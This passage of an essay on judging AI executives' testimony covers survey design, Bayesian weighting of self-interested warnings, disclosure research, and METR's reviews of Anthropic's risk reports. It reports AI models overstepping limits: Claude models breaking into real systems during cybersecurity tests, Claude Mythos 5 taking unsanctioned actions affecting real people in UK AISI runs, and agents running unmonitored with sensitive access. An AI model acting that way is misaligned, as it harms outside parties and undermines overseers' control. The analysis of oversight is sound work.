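Suppose the measure is the share of leaders who put the risk above some level, and the researchers choose the level so that about half of them do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, at the usual standard of significance, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

people, or about 400. Two groups need 800 replies. The founder survey had a response rate of about 16%, which would mean 5,000 invitations:

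800 ÷ 0.16 = 5,000

That is enough to compare two remedies among exposed leaders, or to run the variant with random exemptions. It takes four times as many replies to show that the effect is 10 points larger among exposed leaders than among unexposed ones, because there are four groups instead of two, and each must be twice as large to offset the added random error.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by comparing average probabilities instead of counting the leaders above a threshold. The table assumes leaders' estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points. The last row also assumes that estimates from a few weeks earlier correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, which removes about half of the random variation.

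| Comparison of two remedies | Replies | Invitations at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed leaders only, share above a line | 800 | 5,000 |
| Exposed against unexposed, share above a line | 3,200 | 20,000 |
| Exposed against unexposed, average probability | 1,130 | 7,100 |
| The same, adjusted for earlier estimates | 580 | 3,600 |

*Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance* (Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer, 2025) describes a planned study of this kind, which would survey managers three to four weeks before giving some of them information. The last figure in the table is optimistic because it assumes that everyone who answers the first survey also answers the second. A third remedy would increase the number of replies by half.

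The researchers could return a year later to see whether any change in belief had affected what the companies did. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, did this with German firms that had received information about AI's benefits. Firms were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who answered had a lot of authority. A follow-up with technology leaders could check whether those who came to see less danger also spent less on safety.

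Such an experiment would not work on the heads of frontier developers, whose testimony matters most. There are perhaps a dozen of them, and at a 16% response rate about two would reply. Even if all 12 did, each of the two groups would have only six people. If five people in one group and one in the other saw a serious danger, the difference would still not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The executives would also recognise the purpose of the experiment at once, and might well discuss it with each other.

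A study of 800 other leaders would help only indirectly in judging these 12. It could show that the threat of a licence makes technology leaders see less danger on average, but not whether Sam Altman or Jensen Huang reacts the same way. An average fall of 10 points might come from a few leaders who changed their estimates a lot and many who did not change them at all.

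## Deciding how much weight a leader's word deserves

A senator who hears Sam Altman or Jensen Huang testify has to decide how far to believe him. She needs to estimate how much more likely he would be to make his statement if the risk were high than if it were low. She can do this without knowing whether he is biased, which no experiment will show.

### Three statements, one starting point

Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high. Bayes' theorem then gives her new estimate after a warning. For a leader who gains from alarm, and who would warn 80% of the time if the risk were high and 60% of the time if it were low, the calculation is

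(0.20 × 0.8) ÷ (0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.6) = 0.16 ÷ 0.64 = 25%

The table applies the same formula to two other statements. All the figures are invented.

| Statement | Probability if the risk is high | Probability if the risk is low | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a leader who gains by it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Warning that costs the leader | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% |
| Reassurance from a leader who fears rules | 0.7 | 0.9 | 16% |

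The self-serving warning and the self-serving reassurance each shift her estimate by about five points or less, because the leader would probably have said the same thing anyway. They still shift it a little, which is why a motive alone never shows that a statement is false. The warning against the leader's own interests shifts her estimate much further, even though this leader would keep quiet half the time when the risk was high, because the leader is five times as likely to give that warning when the risk is high as when it is low.

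That result depends heavily on the 0.1 chance that the leader would have given the warning if the risk were low. If the leader secretly expected some benefit and that chance were 30%, her estimate would rise only to 29%. So she has to ask whether the leader would have made the same sacrifice if there were little danger.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, accused Anthropic of acting against its stated principles. In his reply, Amodei listed steps that he said had been very costly commercially, including strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply in full. The safeguards are good evidence that Anthropic takes biological misuse seriously, because they would have little point if the models could not help anyone build a weapon.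 Turning away Chinese customers may also have cost a great deal, but a leader who thought AI was perfectly safe might do so for geopolitical reasons. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of the steps.

### Ten executives with the same stake

If ten executives who all gain from alarm give the same warning, the senator might apply the first row of the table ten times, which would raise her estimate from 20% to 82%. This is valid only if, for a given true level of risk, each executive is equally likely to warn whether or not the others do. Executives with a shared stake probably don't meet this condition, because whatever tempts one of them to exaggerate probably tempts the others.

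Suppose there is a 60% chance that warning about AI currently serves the executives' interests, perhaps because a favourable bill is pending, and that if so, all ten will warn whatever they know. Otherwise, each warns only after finding evidence of danger. Each has a 50% chance of finding it if the risk is high and no chance if the risk is low. A single executive still warns with probability 0.8 if the risk is high (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) and 0.6 if it is low. But the probability that all ten warn is 0.6004 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low, so hearing warnings from all ten leaves her estimate of the probability that the risk is high at 20%. She learns less from ten warnings than from one, because unanimity suggests that warning serves the executives' interests.

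This assumes that honest executives look for evidence separately. If they had all read the same test results, their statements would count as one piece of evidence and she would end up at 25%. Either way, she should count distinct stakes and sources of information rather than people. The same applies to ten investors who call the danger overblown. Agreement between Huang and Amodei about a particular danger would be stronger evidence than agreement within either group, since the two men have different commercial interests.

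### Biased but informed

A leader with a stake in the answer can still be a better source than an impartial outsider. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new model is dangerous. An outsider who knows nothing about the company's tests is just as likely to call the model safe if it is dangerous as if it is safe, so his opinion leaves the senator's estimate at 20%. The chief executive wants to launch the model, but she has read the tests. Suppose she would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe but only 40% of the time if it were dangerous, because bad results would make her engineers object and her lawyers nervous. The senator's estimate should then fall to 10% if she calls the model safe and rise to 60% if she doesn't.

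Companies' admissions are valuable for the same reason. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers that it had earlier missed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also pointed to its disclosure that agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left these out if it could.

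### Believing the danger without accepting the rule

A senator who fully believes a warning still needs to work out which law to pass. Suppose the warning persuades her to raise her estimate of the chance of a disaster from 2% to 6%. A licence that would prevent one disaster in ten now removes 0.6 percentage points of risk instead of 0.2, and a rule that would prevent half of them removes 3 points instead of 1. The warning has tripled the value of both rules, but she needs other evidence to judge what share of disasters each would prevent and what it would cost.

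She therefore has to weigh the leader's advice on rules separately. A leader whose company would gain from licensing might be almost as likely to recommend it if it were useless, so the recommendation is weak evidence that licensing works, even when the leader's fear is sincere and well founded. Mowshowitz is very worried about AI, yet he judged that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

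### What happens when leaders disclose a stake

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. But disclosure can make things worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. When advisers with a conflict had to disclose it, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

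Disclosure could have the same effect at a hearing. Suppose a leader mentions his shares, and a senator responds by subtracting 3 points from his estimate of the danger. If disclosing them makes him comfortable adding another 5 points to the estimate, she ends up 2 points further from the truth than if he had not mentioned the shares.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) gives two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Some exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount what they said, while others seemed to feel that disclosure gave them moral permission to exaggerate. The paper also reports that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A committee could arrange this comparison by seating a chief executive next to an expert with no stake in the outcome and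 asking both the same questions.

Later work is slightly more encouraging. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could decline a conflict of interest in advance, many did so because they would have had to disclose it. Concern for reputation may also restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers in a coin-jar experiment who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can aggravate a conflict but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Reputation does little to restrain forecasts of catastrophe, however, because a leader can be wrong about those for decades without damage to their reputation.

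Some experiments do find that disclosure protects people. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argued that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors, the subject of their article, are often biased without intending to be, and a patient who trusts her doctor's honesty may see no reason to discount the advice. Likewise, a senator who decides that Amodei or Huang is sincere may stop discounting his claims, even though people can sincerely believe conclusions they reached through motivated reasoning.

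### What leaders could do about their own bias

Trying to be fair does not seem to be enough to prevent bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Participants who were told only to be as objective and unbiased as possible still favoured the study they agreed with. The bias disappeared among those who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This fits the bargaining experiments, in which listing the weaknesses of one's own case helped but learning about the bias did not.

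Before a safety test, a company's leaders can write down which result would stop the launch and how many times the engineers may repeat the test. This makes them decide both before they know which answers would be convenient.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think more even-handedly when they expect to justify themselves to someone whose opinion they do not know. When they know the opinion, they tend to shift towards it. Chief executives usually know what their investors want to hear, so answering to an internal reviewer who keeps her opinion to herself may make them more even-handed than another board presentation would.

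Leaders could also make forecasts that someone later scores. In a large forecasting tournament, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate over four years. Everyone in the tournament received scores, so the result does not show how much scoring helped. Scores are still useful to listeners. If a leader gives each of 50 possible incidents a 20% chance and only four happen, listeners can adjust her next forecasts downward.

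Most leaders' warnings are too vague to check against events. Amodei said only that a swarm of agents could take over the internet by September 2027, so he will not have been wrong if none does. If he had given probabilities for that and for a few dozen smaller incidents, people could have judged how well he estimates such risks. A good record on small incidents may not carry over to catastrophes, though.

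### Checking the evidence instead of the speaker

Listeners can rely less on a leader's word when someone else can examine the company's evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has examined Anthropic's evidence several times. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its case combined several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

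METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason, mainly the limits of what the models could do rather than the safeguards or the alignment training. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

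Anthropic and METR both rated the risk as low, but for different reasons, and that difference matters more than the agreement. Someone who read only the ratings would miss it. If a model is safe because it is well aligned, a more capable model trained the same way may be safe too, but if it is safe because it could not do much harm, that protection shrinks with every release.

The reviewers also described their work as relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not independently check the facts behind it. METR had better grounds for agreeing in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low (METR, 2026). METR found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, it would probably have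 disagreed, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In both reports, Anthropic reached a conclusion that outsiders shared, on evidence that outsiders found too weak. Motivated reasoning could explain this, and the error in the miscounted answer was convenient for Anthropic. But haste would explain both reports just as well, and one miscounted answer isn't enough to show a pattern.

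By the autumn METR could look at more than reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team was already examining Amodei's main reason for slowing down, that AI was speeding up the development of its successors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but said those models might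 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This supports Amodei on a point where his word alone was weak evidence. But the public cannot check it because, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, but readers must still take someone's word, this time that of METR, which has less to gain than Amodei. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objected to this kind of arrangement more generally. She argued that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are not settled, and that people cannot develop safety standards while relying on judgments they cannot inspect.

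### Incident reports

Incidents that have already happened leave less room for opinion. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had seen AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how preparing for outside review can expose what a company missed. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported in July that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found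 no other incidents as serious, although it used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

Companies' explanations of their own incidents need the same caution as any other testimony. In these four cases, someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. Misconfiguration could not explain what happened in a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had switched on internet access deliberately, and Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged.

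Incident counts can also mislead. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, so it may look more dangerous. Readers can compare incident reports only if companies also disclose how thoroughly they searched.

### The reviewers' own stake

Reviewers can be dependent on the companies they review. Donations fund METR, which does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations but accepts free use of their models. It also competes with them for staff, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes has written, and Bot Mutiny reported that one member of METR's team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

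In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. Gyges cites friendships between the two staffs, METR's size (about 35 people) and funding that came indirectly from a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the donors intended the money for METR. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Audits required by law, such as those Illinois will mandate from 2028, would remove that weakness, but letting a company choose and pay its own auditor creates another.

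METR has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so it does not appear beholden to the company. But the senator can still consider METR's incentives, just as with a chief executive. A reviewer who needs continued access has some reason to agree with the company and little reason to embarrass it. METR's finding that the evidence was weak therefore deserves more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.
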